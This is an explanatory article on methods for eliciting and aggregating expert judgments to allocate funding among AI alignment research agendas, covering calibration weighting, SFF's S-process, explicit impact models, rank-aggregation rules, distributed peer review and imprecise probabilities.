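An expert who did well on one set of questions may have been lucky. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, checked this with 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They repeatedly set the experts' weights using 80% of a study's test questions, then used the remaining 20% to compare the weighted panel with an equally weighted one. On an index that multiplies calibration by information, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would have a probability of about 0.001.

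Performance weighting did better because it produced narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted panels scored about twice as high on information as the equal-weight panels, but only about three-quarters as high on calibration. A funder who mainly wants to avoid surprises might therefore still prefer equal weights.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, a later paper by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021), covers about 530 experts and 580 test questions. The researchers shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel to see how much the experts' scores would differ by luck alone. The real scores differed far more, so some experts were better at this than their colleagues. Cooke co-wrote both studies of his own method, so independent checks would be useful, but the basic finding that experts differ in skill is hard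 to explain away.

The more serious limitation for alignment is that these studies could only test experts on questions with known answers. They show that skill on some test questions carries over to similar ones, but they can't show that it carries over to a question nobody can check, such as how much a research agenda would reduce the risk from AI systems more capable than people.

### What to test alignment experts on

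A good test question draws on the same knowledge as the real question and has an answer that the expert can't look up but that will be known before funders have to pay out the money. Alignment has a few candidate questions, but none is ideal.

Questions about research milestones are the easiest to write. For example, a funder could ask how many percentage points better than a simple baseline the best interpretability-based lie detector will score on a named test by next June. Twenty such questions across several agendas would be enough for a first look at calibration. But people who follow benchmarks closely would do well on them, and someone can be very good at predicting next year's scores without knowing whether the scores matter.

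A funder could also pay a team to repeat published alignment experiments on newer models and ask experts to predict the results. This would take weeks or months rather than years, and it would test whether an expert can tell a solid method from one that worked only in the original setting, which matters to a funder. Evidence that IDEA groups can predict replications suggests the task is feasible.

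Past grants are more directly relevant, but their outcomes are harder to establish. In Sempere's *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, participants judged grants that were old enough for some information about their success to exist. They had to estimate each grant's value compared with what would have happened without it, and nobody has measured that. A funder could test experts against the number of papers produced or researchers who stayed in the field, but those counts don't measure the value the experts were asked to estimate. Many experts will also remember how well-known grants turned out.

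Given these problems, it would be rash to base nearly all of the weight on test questions, as in the example of experts A and B above. The funder could use the questions more modestly by telling experts, before they make their real estimates, how often their ranges missed the correct answer. It could also check whether the panel's conclusion changes when the worst-calibrated members are left out. Neither use requires assuming that the best short-term forecaster is the best judge of an agenda.

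### Curves instead of single numbers

A single number for each agenda isn't enough to decide how to divide a budget, because the value of another dollar usually falls as a project gets more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, supports many AI safety organisations. It asks its experts for curves that show how the value of another dollar changes as a project's funding grows, a method it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process".

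For each applicant, each expert, called a recommender, specifies a marginal utility function, which gives the value of the next dollar at every level of funding. In a 2021 round, recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the point where more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between. They discussed the applicants and revised their curves. Tallinn drew similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he valued letting each one direct another dollar. The software then simulated the recommenders taking turns to give $1,000 to whichever applicant they valued most at that point.

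Take one recommender and two applicants. The first dollar to applicant X is worth 10 units, and the value falls in a straight line to zero at $400,000. The first dollar to applicant Y is worth 6 units, falling to zero at $600,000. The first $160,000 all goes to X, until another dollar there is also worth 6. After that the two share the money so that their next dollars stay equally valuable:

| Budget | X gets | Y gets | Value of the next dollar to either |
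|---|---|---|---|
| $160,000 | $160,000 | $0 | 6 |
| $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | 5 |
| $440,000 | $240,000 | $200,000 | 4 |

X is the better choice for a small donor, but Y gets most of each dollar after the first $160,000. No one could have worked that out from knowing only that the recommender preferred X to Y.

After its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund reran its simulation of the recommenders' curves with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million, and published the results for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). With an extra $5 million, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, would get $780,000 and METR, which evaluates AI models, would get $220,000. With an extra $15 million, SecureBio would get $950,000 and METR $1.21 million. Part of this shift towards METR may come from how the simulation divided the last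 $10 million among recommenders, but a plain ranking of the two organisations could not have produced either set of figures.

Twelve recommenders took part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 S-Process, which led to $34.33 million in recommended grants (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). The fund expected to distribute $34.92 million, because some applicants had already received advances larger than their final recommendations. About $29 million of the recommended money was for work on AI (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 2025). Much of that was for policy, journalism and other work outside alignment research. For 2026, the fund estimated a total of $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds, including $10 million to $20 million for the main track and $2 million to $4 million for each of five smaller tracks and themed rounds.

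The S-process doesn't require recommenders to agree. In 2025 they worked in a main track and two smaller ones, one focused on freedom and the other on fairness. Of the $1.607 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long worked on the theory of AI alignment, the freedom track's recommenders contributed $1.561 million and the main track's $46,000. An average score might have hidden this strong support from a few people. The main track's recommenders may have contributed little without disliking the institute, because once one recommender has funded an applicant generously, every recommender values another dollar for it less.

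The fund added a simulated recommender, which used the average of everyone's curves, to help applicants with broad support. It accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, and $3.58 million of the year's total.

The S-process makes judgments explicit, but it doesn't make most of them testable. Nobody can observe whether the first dollar to X was worth 10 units. The fund's budget estimates can be tested, and they have been consistently too low. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the 2025 figures, the total exceeded the estimate in all six rounds reported from the second half of 2022 to 2025, including 2025, when the estimate was $10 million to $20 million. Anyone reading the 2026 estimate can take that record into account, which would be impossible if the fund had only promised "a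 substantial sum".

### One organisation's path to impact

An explicit model breaks a project's effect into steps and puts a number on each. In 2022 Sempere built such a model for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies AI policy. GovAI had received $429,770 from Open Philanthropy through Oxford University in 2018. Sempere supposed that GovAI could help if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks) was built before 2030, in Britain, and by Google DeepMind. GovAI's work would then raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%.

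He gave a quick figure for each step, then replaced each with a 90% range. He used lognormal distributions for the ranges, which have a long tail of high values, and cut them off at 100%.

| Step | First figure | 90% range | Mean of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 9.0% |
| In Britain, if so | 30% | 10% to 50% | 25.1% |
| By DeepMind, if so | 90% | 80% to 100% | 89.0% |
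| Rise in the chance of a good outcome | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points | 2.6 points |
| Product | 0.162% | | 0.052% |

The products in the last row differ from those Sempere published. He gave 0.081% for the first version, which is half of 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05. He probably also multiplied by the initial 50% chance of a good outcome, although the rise of 5 points already accounts for it. For the version with ranges he gave 0.52%, ten times what his ranges imply, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. He then used a third figure, 0.72%, to work out what the reduction in risk would be worth.

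Supporters of explicit models think that finding these mistakes shows the method working as it should. Sempere published his inputs and code, so a reader can find the mistakes with a calculator. If he had written only that GovAI was "an outstanding opportunity", readers could not have seen the same mistakes in his reasoning.

The mistakes also show that using numbers did little to protect Sempere from error. His ranges put the middle value for GovAI's influence at about 1 point instead of 5, so the second estimate should have been lower than the first. It came out about six times higher, and Sempere wrote that a difference of roughly an order of magnitude was no surprise. Even a tenfold error is hard to notice when people already expect estimates to vary that much.

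The correction does not change the decision in this case. Sempere borrowed another researcher's estimate that reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth $100 million to $1 billion. GovAI's work would be worth $7.2 billion to $72 billion at the published figure of 0.72 points, and $520 million to $5.2 billion at the corrected figure of 0.052 points. Both ranges are far above GovAI's budget. But if a rival organisation had an estimate of 0.2 points, the correction would move GovAI from above it to below it.

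The more basic weakness is that the answer depends heavily on one guess, even if the arithmetic is correct. Sempere based the 5-point rise mostly on GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, having taken a senior post at DeepMind. Sempere could imagine a better estimate being anywhere from under 0.5 points to over 5. At 0.5 points, the first result falls from 0.162% to 0.016%. The model also counts no benefit from GovAI if AGI arrives after 2030 or in another country, so its results may be too low for reasons that the ranges in the table don't cover. Estimates for alignment agendas would also depend heavily on a guess, since there is usually the least evidence about how much the research would change the outcome.

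Sempere recommended explicit models for important decisions and quicker comparisons for minor ones. He had asked six researchers to estimate the relative value of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grants, which took each researcher about two to three hours. A proper model takes longer and needs a clear account of how the project is supposed to help, which many small grants don't have.

### Probabilities of catastrophe

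The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland shows how structured elicitation works on a large scale. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts gave probabilities only for risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 answers.

The experts answered twice, once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. With mitigations, the average estimated chance of catastrophe within five years fell by 10 percentage points to 12% for dangerous capabilities, and by 8 points to 9% for AI misalignment. Saeri and colleagues warn against treating these falls as the value of working on each risk, because risks that start higher have more room to fall and experts may have pictured different policies. The scenarios also cover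 everything governments and companies might do, so the 8-point fall doesn't measure what alignment research in particular would achieve.

Probabilities also depend heavily on how the event is defined. In the study, severe damage to democracy could count as a catastrophe, as could mass deaths or huge financial losses, so two experts who both answered 20% may have had different disasters in mind. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for far worse events, such as the deaths of 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms.

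They chose people for their knowledge of AI risks rather than their forecasting record, and they acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People worried about AI may also have been more eager to take part. The averages therefore show what this group believed, and a funder would need something like Cooke's test questions to know how far to adjust them.

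Because the researchers asked for whole distributions, they could see what the experts disagreed about. Most agreed on moderately bad outcomes but differed sharply on the chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also separated mostly factual disagreements, such as who is exposed to a risk, from mostly moral ones, such as who should be responsible for it, and more evidence could settle only the factual ones.

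### The charge of false precision

Critics of numerical estimates object that an expert who writes "12%" usually can't tell whether the right figure is 12% or 20%. Once the figure is in a spreadsheet, people add it, multiply it and compare it with other figures as if it were a measurement.

Supporters reply that experts don't have to give a single figure. Delphi studies can collect distributions, experts using IDEA give a lowest and a highest value, and Cooke's model requires ranges. An expert who knows little about learning theory can say that a project has between a 1% and 60% chance of producing a useful result, which is more honest than answering 12% and more informative than not answering.

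Ranges can also change the conclusion. If Sempere's four ranges are independent, GovAI's effect has a median of about 0.011% and a 90% range from roughly 0.0006% to 0.2%. The mean, 0.052%, is almost five times the median because it includes a small chance of a very large effect. The single figure of 0.162% doesn't show this difference. A funder who maximises expected value would use the mean, but one who wants a grant that will probably achieve something would look at the median and might choose differently.

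But ranges can also be too precise. Sempere thought his participants' ranges were generally too narrow, with many spanning only a factor of ten, and suspected that some people were estimating an average effect rather than the range of possible effects. Cooke's calibration score can detect ranges that are too narrow, provided there are test questions. For a claim such as "this agenda would cut the risk of catastrophe by between 0.1 and 10 points", there are no past cases to test an expert on, so the limits of the range are also guesses.

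## The case for rankings

An expert who can't say whether an agenda would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points or by 10 may still be confident that it would cut the risk more than some other agenda would. People who favour rankings ask experts only for such comparisons. They argue that people compare options more reliably than they score them, which experiments can test. They also argue that a ranking doesn't depend on how each person uses a rating scale, which is true by definition.

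A funder who collects rankings doesn't need to know which reviewers score harshly, or decide whether the lowest answer on a scale should count as 1, 0 or −10 (the value used in Gekker and colleagues' workshop).

One person's standards can also drift. Michael Merrifield, an astronomer, had three weeks to grade 113 proposals for time on the European Southern Observatory's telescopes, which would take a full working week at 20 minutes each. In *Telescope time without tears*, Merrifield and Saari (2009) argue that nobody can keep a consistent standard over so many proposals, so the first and last grades aren't comparable. They proposed having each reviewer rank a few proposals instead.

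A funder who does this still has to turn several rankings into one.

### The Borda count

The simplest common rule for combining rankings is the Borda count. With four agendas, an expert's first choice gets 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last 0, and the funder adds up the points from all the experts. An agenda gets one point each time an expert ranks it above another agenda, so its total is the number of head-to-head comparisons it wins across the panel.

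The Borda count treats every step down a ranking as equally large, which can penalise an option that divides people. Suppose six graders each rank a pile of six exam papers. One paper comes 1st, 1st, 1st, 2nd, 5th and 6th, and another comes 2nd, 2nd, 2nd, 3rd, 3rd and 3rd. With 6 points for first place and 1 for last, the first paper gets 26 points and the second gets 27. Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2016) give this example in *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?* and point out that the first exam paper may be excellent and its two low ranks may be mistakes. An agenda that half a panel considers the best could lose to a safe second choice in the same way.

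Caragiannis and colleagues analyzed online courses where students grade each other by ranking small random piles of papers. They compared the Borda count with other rules that use only the places each paper received. The Borda count is the best of these rules if graders make no mistakes, and it came extremely close to the best in every case they tried with error-prone graders.

### Kemeny's rule

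The mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing the ranking that contradicts as few of the experts' pairwise judgments as possible. This gives an answer even when the majority's preferences form a cycle. Suppose nine reviewers rank three agendas:

- Four rank evaluations first, then oversight, then interpretability.
- Three rank oversight first, then interpretability, then evaluations.
- Two rank interpretability first, then evaluations, then oversight.

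Evaluations beat oversight by 6 to 3, oversight beats interpretability by 7 to 2, and interpretability beats evaluations by 5 to 4. The nine reviewers made 27 pairwise judgments in total, and each of the six possible orders contradicts some of them:

| Order | Judgments it contradicts | Likelihood compared with the top row |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations, oversight, interpretability | 10 | 1 |
| Oversight, interpretability, evaluations | 12 | 0.44 |
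| Oversight, evaluations, interpretability | 13 | 0.30 |
| Interpretability, evaluations, oversight | 14 | 0.20 |
| Evaluations, interpretability, oversight | 15 | 0.13 |
| Interpretability, oversight, evaluations | 17 | 0.06 |

Kemeny's rule picks the order in the top row, which overrides only the narrowest majority, the 5 to 4 vote for interpretability over evaluations. Under the Borda count, evaluations and oversight tie for first with 10 points each.

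The economist Peyton Young showed why Kemeny's rule suits experts who act as witnesses. Suppose that the agendas have a true order and that each expert has the same chance *p*, above one half, of judging any pair correctly, independently of the others. If an order contradicts *D* of the *N* judgments, the likelihood of those judgments, assuming the order is true, is proportional to

*p*^(*N* − *D*) × (1 − *p*)^*D*

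This is largest when *D* is smallest, so Kemeny's ranking is the most likely true order.

The last column of the table uses this formula with *p* = 60%. If all six orders were equally plausible beforehand, evaluations would have a 53% chance of being the best agenda, oversight 35% and interpretability 12%. The ranking alone would not show that the panel's top choice is only slightly more likely than not to be right. Even 53% is probably too high for a real panel, because the formula treats the experts' errors as independent.

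Kemeny's rule is hard to apply to long lists. Three agendas have 6 possible orders, but the 76 areas that O'Brien and colleagues ranked have about 2 × 10¹¹¹. *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking problem* (Wang, Alfaro and Bengs, 2025) notes that finding Kemeny's ranking is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every long list. Researchers often use an approximation instead.

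### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model turns wins and losses into a strength for each option. If agenda *a* has strength *s*ₐ and agenda *b* has strength *s*_b, the probability that an expert prefers *a* is

*s*ₐ / (*s*ₐ + *s*_b)

A statistician then finds the strengths that make the experts' answers most probable. Suppose experts prefer evaluations to oversight three times out of four, and oversight to interpretability two times out of three. The strengths are then 6, 2 and 1, and the model predicts that experts would prefer evaluations to interpretability 6 times out of 7 (86%), even if nobody has compared them. A panel can therefore skip many pairs, as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the agendas.

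Strengths measure how consistently experts prefer one agenda to another, not how much better it is, so they are not cardinal judgments. If every expert considers evaluations very slightly better than oversight, evaluations win every comparison and the estimated ratio of their strengths has no upper limit. A funder who gave evaluations three times as much money as oversight because their strengths were 6 and 2 would be misreading the model.

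The model's assumptions about how people choose can also be wrong. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting*, warn that methods built on such a model are likely to do badly when the data don't fit it. They studied an alternative that needs no model, the Borda count, applied to many rankings of small sets of options. If the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer lists, the expected Borda scores order the options by strength.

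Chen and colleagues also worked out when the Borda count finds the right top *k* options, which is what a funder with *k* grants needs. Its reliability depends on the gap in expected score between the last option that should get a grant and the first that shouldn't. The gap needed for a reliable result shrinks with the square root of the number of rankings, so halving it takes four times as many rankings. When the gap can be small enough, any method will, in the worst case, choose the wrong set at least one time in seven. A few more reviewers will therefore do little to settle a close call at the cutoff.

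### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow's theorem seems to count against every way of combining rankings except copying a single expert, because no other rule meets all of its conditions. One condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the order of two agendas should depend only on how the experts order those two. The Borda count and Kemeny's rule both break it. In the example with nine reviewers, the Borda count ties evaluations with oversight. If the funder removes interpretability from the list, evaluations beat oversight by 6 points to 3, although no reviewer has changed their mind about either agenda.

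Letting a third agenda affect a group's choice between two others is hard to justify when the experts are stakeholders, but it makes sense when they are witnesses, because their opinions of the third agenda are evidence about the other two. If experts think that oversight is far better than interpretability and that interpretability is about as good as evaluations, that is some evidence that oversight is better than evaluations. A rule that met the independence condition could not use that evidence.

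Arrow's theorem also doesn't involve truth or probability, so it doesn't limit how often a rule finds the correct order. Under Young's assumptions, Kemeny's ranking becomes almost certain to be correct as the number of experts grows. Arrow's theorem does mean that adding or removing an agenda can change the order of the others, so a funder who uses rankings needs to choose carefully which agendas to include.

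### Agendas that some experts leave out

Combining rankings is harder when some experts leave agendas out. On the hypothetical panel of five, all the experts ranked evaluations, oversight and interpretability in that order, but only experts 4 and 5 placed learning theory, which they put first. There are at least three reasonable ways to extend the Borda count to these answers:

| Agenda | Points if unplaced means last | Wins minus losses | Share of comparisons won |
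|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 13 | +8 | 83% (10 of 12) |
| Oversight | 8 | −2 | 42% (5 of 12) |
| Learning theory | 6 | +6 | 100% (6 of 6) |
| Interpretability | 3 | −12 | 0% (0 of 12) |

A funder with two grants would give one to evaluations under all three methods. It would give the other to oversight if it counted areas an expert didn't place as last, and to learning theory under either of the other methods. The experts' answers are the same in all three columns, so which area gets the second grant depends on the funder's choice of method.

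Treating unplaced agendas as last turns three experts' missing rankings into nine lost comparisons. Peter Emerson defends a related method in *The original Borda count and partial voting* (2013). A voter who ranks only three options gives them 3, 2 and 1 points, while one who ranks four gives 4, 3, 2 and 1. On this panel, evaluations would get 15 points, oversight 10, learning theory 8 and interpretability 5, so oversight would again get the second grant. Emerson's method encourages people to rank more options by giving more influence to those who do. That can be useful in an election, but it would reward an alignment expert for ranking agendas they know nothing about.

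Cullinan, Hsiao and Polett's *A Borda count for partially ordered ballots* (2014) gives an option 2 points for every option a voter places below it and 1 point for every option the voter doesn't compare it with. This always produces the same order as ranking options by their wins minus their losses. If a voter leaves an agenda out, it therefore moves towards the middle of the ranking rather than the bottom.

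The share of comparisons won ignores missing comparisons, which can give a few supporters a lot of power. Learning theory would still have a perfect record, based on one person's opinion, even if expert 5 had also left it out. Kemeny's rule has the same weakness and would put learning theory first, because doing so contradicts none of the answers. The Bradley-Terry model can't give it a finite strength, because learning theory has never lost a comparison.

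The best method depends on why the experts left the agenda out, which the funder can usually find out by asking them. If the funder gave each expert a random selection of agendas to rank, the missing answers are not evidence about learning theory, and the share of comparisons it won is a fair estimate. If only people who already believe in learning theory know enough to rank it, its perfect record is misleading. If experts tend to skip agendas they consider hopeless, treating unplaced agendas as last may be closest to what they think.

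Adding up points can go wrong even when no expert makes a mistake. In *Stochastic Rank Aggregation*, Niu, Lan and colleagues (2013) imagine four items whose true order is *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, and three people who each compare two of them. One correctly ranks *a* above *b*, another *b* above *c*, and the third *c* above *d*. With 3 points for a first place and 2 for a second, *b* and *c* get 5 points each, *a* gets 3 and *d* gets 2. The best item comes third because it appears in only one comparison. Ranking by the share of comparisons won puts *a* first but ties *b* with *c*, while Kemeny's rule finds the whole order.

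Niu and colleagues also tested several methods on lists of search results. In most cases, methods built on comparisons or on whole lists beat methods that directly used an item's position in each incomplete list. In Wang and colleagues' tests on incomplete rankings, simple scoring rules, including a version of the Borda count, did consistently better than the leading approximation to a version of Kemeny's rule that allows ties. A Borda count usually adds up positions, but this version averages an item's estimated chance of beating each of the others. Both studies therefore support using comparisons rather than positions when rankings are incomplete.

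### Applicants who rank each other

Merrifield and Saari designed their telescope scheme around incomplete rankings. They wanted to share out the work of a committee that received more than a thousand applications every half-year, so they made the applicants the reviewers:

1. Each applicant receives a few proposals from other people in the same sub-field.
2. The applicant ranks them in the order they expect the whole community to choose, which may differ from their own. An applicant who misses the deadline loses their own place in the competition.
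3. The organisers combine the rankings with a Borda count, dividing each proposal's points by the most it could have received. This is its share of comparisons won.
4. Applicants whose rankings are close to the combined ranking move up a few places, and those whose rankings are far from it may move down.

The organisers decide who reviews what, so a proposal can't benefit from being ranked only by its supporters. In a simulation with 100 proposals, Merrifield and Saari assumed that reviewers couldn't tell apart proposals within ten places of each other. When each reviewer ranked eight proposals, the errors in the combined ranking were about as large as that uncertainty. They then assumed that 10% of the reviewers ranked at random and 5% deliberately reversed their rankings. Most of these reviewers stood out because they disagreed strongly with the combined ranking, and leaving out the worst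 of them improved the result.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried the scheme on grant proposals for sensor research due in October 2013. According to NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter*, each applicant had 30 days to review and rank seven proposals from a group of about 25 to 40. Reviewers could tie proposals, which then shared the points for their places. A reviewer whose ranking perfectly matched the combined ranking earned a bonus equivalent to about two places. A reviewer whose placements were off by a total of 18 places, out of a maximum of 24, earned a quarter of that bonus.

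The scheme did not deter applicants. NSF (2016) reports that the competition drew 131 projects, more than any of the programme's previous 14 rounds, and that proposals received more thorough reviews than usual. This shows that the scheme was workable, but not that it picked better projects. A committee of outside experts that examined the division's work could not assess whether the scheme was as effective as in-person panels (NSF, 2015).

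Other organisations have since compared this kind of reviewing, called distributed peer review, with their usual methods:

- **Gemini Observatory.** In a 2014 trial with Canadian-led proposals, applicants' rankings had some correlation with the committee's grades, and the two largely agreed about the weakest proposals. But the proposals that the committee rated highest were not in the trial, as *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) acknowledges. One reason people gave for staying out was that they expected to get telescope time anyway.
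- **US National Institute of Food and Agriculture.** A 2016 trial found no significant difference from the usual rankings, according to Physics Today's *Distributed peer review passes test for allocating telescope slots*. The institute didn't publish the results, so outsiders can't check them.
- **European Southern Observatory.** An experiment described in *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) found that distributed review was statistically the same as traditional review. The observatory later used it for requests of less than 16 hours, which made up about 20% of observing time, as Universe Today's *ESO is Using a New System to Allocate Telescope Time* reports.

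However, matching a traditional panel is a modest achievement. In *Distributed Peer Review*, Stafford cites research at the Dutch research council, where two panels that saw the same proposals agreed only slightly more than they would by chance.

Stafford, who studies decision-making, helped evaluate a trial at the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder. Each reviewer there scored four or five proposals instead of ranking them. The scores varied so much that adding reviewers, however many, would not have produced a stable order, or even a stable top ten. Stafford suspects that reviewers were applying different criteria, such as methods or possible impact. If he is right, asking for rankings would have solved only part of the problem, because it would have removed the difference between generous and harsh markers but not the disagreement over criteria.

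The Volkswagen team found no sign that applicants had marked down their competitors, which is a risk when competitors judge each other. But reviewers who work alone can't correct each other's misunderstandings, as they could in a panel meeting or in the discussion stage of IDEA.

An alignment funder could use distributed review for individual projects. If every applicant in the Alignment Project's first round had reviewed seven applications, each application could have had seven reviews without the funder recruiting any extra experts. Distributed review would help much less in choosing between agendas. Merrifield and Saari have reviewers rank only proposals from their own sub-field. They suggest that a committee could merge the lists, or that each sub-field could get a share of telescope time based on how many applications or hours it has attracted in the past. NSF likewise left a programme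 director to merge the groups. An alignment funder who copied them would still have to decide how much learning theory should get compared with interpretability.

### When most experts are wrong

Merrifield and Saari's scheme for allocating telescope time rewards reviewers for predicting what everyone else will say. That makes sense for telescope time, since they don't believe the proposals have an objectively correct order. It is a poor incentive when experts are judging a question of fact, because an expert who knows something the others don't could have their own proposal ranked lower for saying so.

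In "surprisingly popular" voting, people also predict each other's answers, but the method uses the predictions to find knowledge that only a minority has. Suppose a researcher asks a crowd whether São Paulo is the capital of Brazil, and 70% wrongly answer yes, expecting 90% of the crowd to agree with them. The other 30% know that the capital is Brasília, but they also know that the mistake is common, so they expect 80% to answer yes. On average, the crowd predicts 87% yes and 13% no. Because far more people answer no than predicted, the method chooses "no", whereas a majority vote would choose "yes".

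Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, tested whether this works when each person ranks only a few items from a long list. They recruited 432 people online and asked about 36 countries, 36 films and 36 paintings, whose true rankings by population, box-office takings and auction price were known. Each question showed five items. Participants ranked them, picked the top one or the top few, and in most versions also predicted how others would answer.

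The researchers combined the answers in two ways. One used the predictions to correct the order within each set of five before joining the sets into a full ranking. The other joined the sets first and corrected the order afterwards. Both came significantly closer to the true order than the Borda count and most of the other standard rules, and correcting each set first worked better. The advantage was especially large for paintings, whose prices few people know. Hosseini and colleagues estimated that fewer than 20% of participants were experts, which is the situation the method is designed for.

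Picking the best two of five items, and predicting which two others would pick, worked about as well as ranking all five and took participants less mental effort. An alignment funder could similarly ask experts for their top two agendas from a short list.

The test was easier than a funder's problem in one respect. Hosseini and colleagues used the true order to choose sets whose neighbouring items were always six places apart, and they had found wider gaps generally made the true order easier to recover. A funder who doesn't know the true order can't space agendas this way, so some comparisons will be much closer.

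The method also assumes that when an answer is more common than predicted, it is because an informed minority chose it. In alignment research, there could be other reasons. If 30% of a panel belongs to a school of thought that the rest of the field believes to be tiny, the school's favourite agenda will be surprisingly popular whether or not the school is right. A funder could still use the predictions to find agendas with more support than the field realises, and then ask the supporters for their evidence.

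## The case for leaving some agendas unranked against each other

Three of the five experts on the hypothetical panel did not rank learning theory. The second of two grants goes to either oversight or learning theory, depending on how a funder interprets those missing rankings. Some philosophers and computer scientists would rather leave such comparisons open. They regard a gap in a ranking as evidence of what experts can and can't judge, and think a funder who fills it is inventing a judgment the experts didn't make.

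A gap in a ranking can come from careful judgment. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, says someone may refuse to give a definite probability out of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't support one. Another philosopher, Mark Kaplan, thinks it is a mistake even to aim for a complete set of preferences when the evidence is poor, because anyone who has one is claiming to know more than the evidence shows.

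### Four sources of a gap

An expert may leave two agendas unranked for quite different reasons:

| Source of the gap | What the expert might say | What might close it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of one option | "I've never read any learning theory." | Reading, or a different expert |
| A near tie | "They're about equally good, and I can't tell which is ahead." | More careful study, though little depends on it |
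| Vague beliefs | "It depends on how AI develops, and I can't put odds on that." | Evidence about how AI is developing |
| Values that resist comparison | "One prevents a rare disaster and the other prevents everyday harm." | Possibly nothing |

An expert's values may not settle how two agendas rank, even when the expert knows all the facts. In *The importance of incompleteness*, the economist Amartya Sen (2018) explores why theories of individual and social choice need to allow for incomplete preferences. In earlier work he distinguished "tentative" incompleteness, which more thought or information may remove, from "assertive" incompleteness, where a person concludes after thinking it through that the options can't be ranked. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can also be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equal. If Chang is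 right, an expert can judge two agendas to be on a par but can't record that judgment on a form that offers only "better", "worse" and "equal".

A funder can test whether an expert who won't choose between two agendas really considers them equal. Suppose the expert has no preference between £1 million for interpretability and £1 million for learning theory, and the funder then raises the interpretability grant to £1.05 million. An expert who considered the two equal should now prefer the larger grant, so one who still can't choose didn't consider them equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses such small improvements to show that indecision and indifference lead to different choices.

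Increasing one grant further shows how wide the gap in the expert's ranking is. An expert who sees a near tie should prefer the larger grant after another few per cent, while one with very vague beliefs might not choose until one grant is several times the size of the other. The test doesn't distinguish vague beliefs from conflicting values, so the funder would also have to ask what information would help the expert decide.

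When a gap in a panel's ranking comes from disagreement, the disagreement can take several forms. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) compares two populations that rank three options. In the first, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the second, half the people rank the options *a*, *b*, *c* and the other half rank them *c*, *b*, *a*. Every pair of options splits both populations evenly, so a funder who counted only pairwise votes couldn't tell the populations apart. The funder could distinguish them by counting first choices, which divide equally among all three options in the first population and between *a* and *c* in the second.

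### A set of probabilities instead of one

An expert may only be able to say that a probability lies between 25% and 75%. The theory of imprecise probability represents such beliefs with a set of probability functions, each of which assigns every possibility an exact probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a definite opinion. The expert ranks agenda A above agenda B only if A has the higher expected value under every function in the set.

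Sets of probabilities preserve a difference that a single probability hides. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses will say that the next toss has a 50% chance of heads. Someone who knows nothing about a possibly biased coin may also say 50%. With sets, the first person's belief is 50% and the second's is the whole range from 0% to 100%. Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference appears after one more toss, which will barely change the first person's mind but may change the second's a lot. That is true, but a funder who writes down "50%" for both an established agenda and an untried one has not recorded the difference.

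The numbers in this example come from *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, and the agenda names are added for illustration. Each agenda's value depends on whether the first dangerous AI systems resemble today's models, and the expert puts the probability of that between 25% and 75%.

| Agenda | Value if they resemble today's models | Value if they don't | Expected value at 25% | Expected value at 75% |
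|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Learning theory | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Evaluations | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The expert can't rank any two of these agendas because, in every pair, one is better at one end of the range and the other is better at the opposite end.

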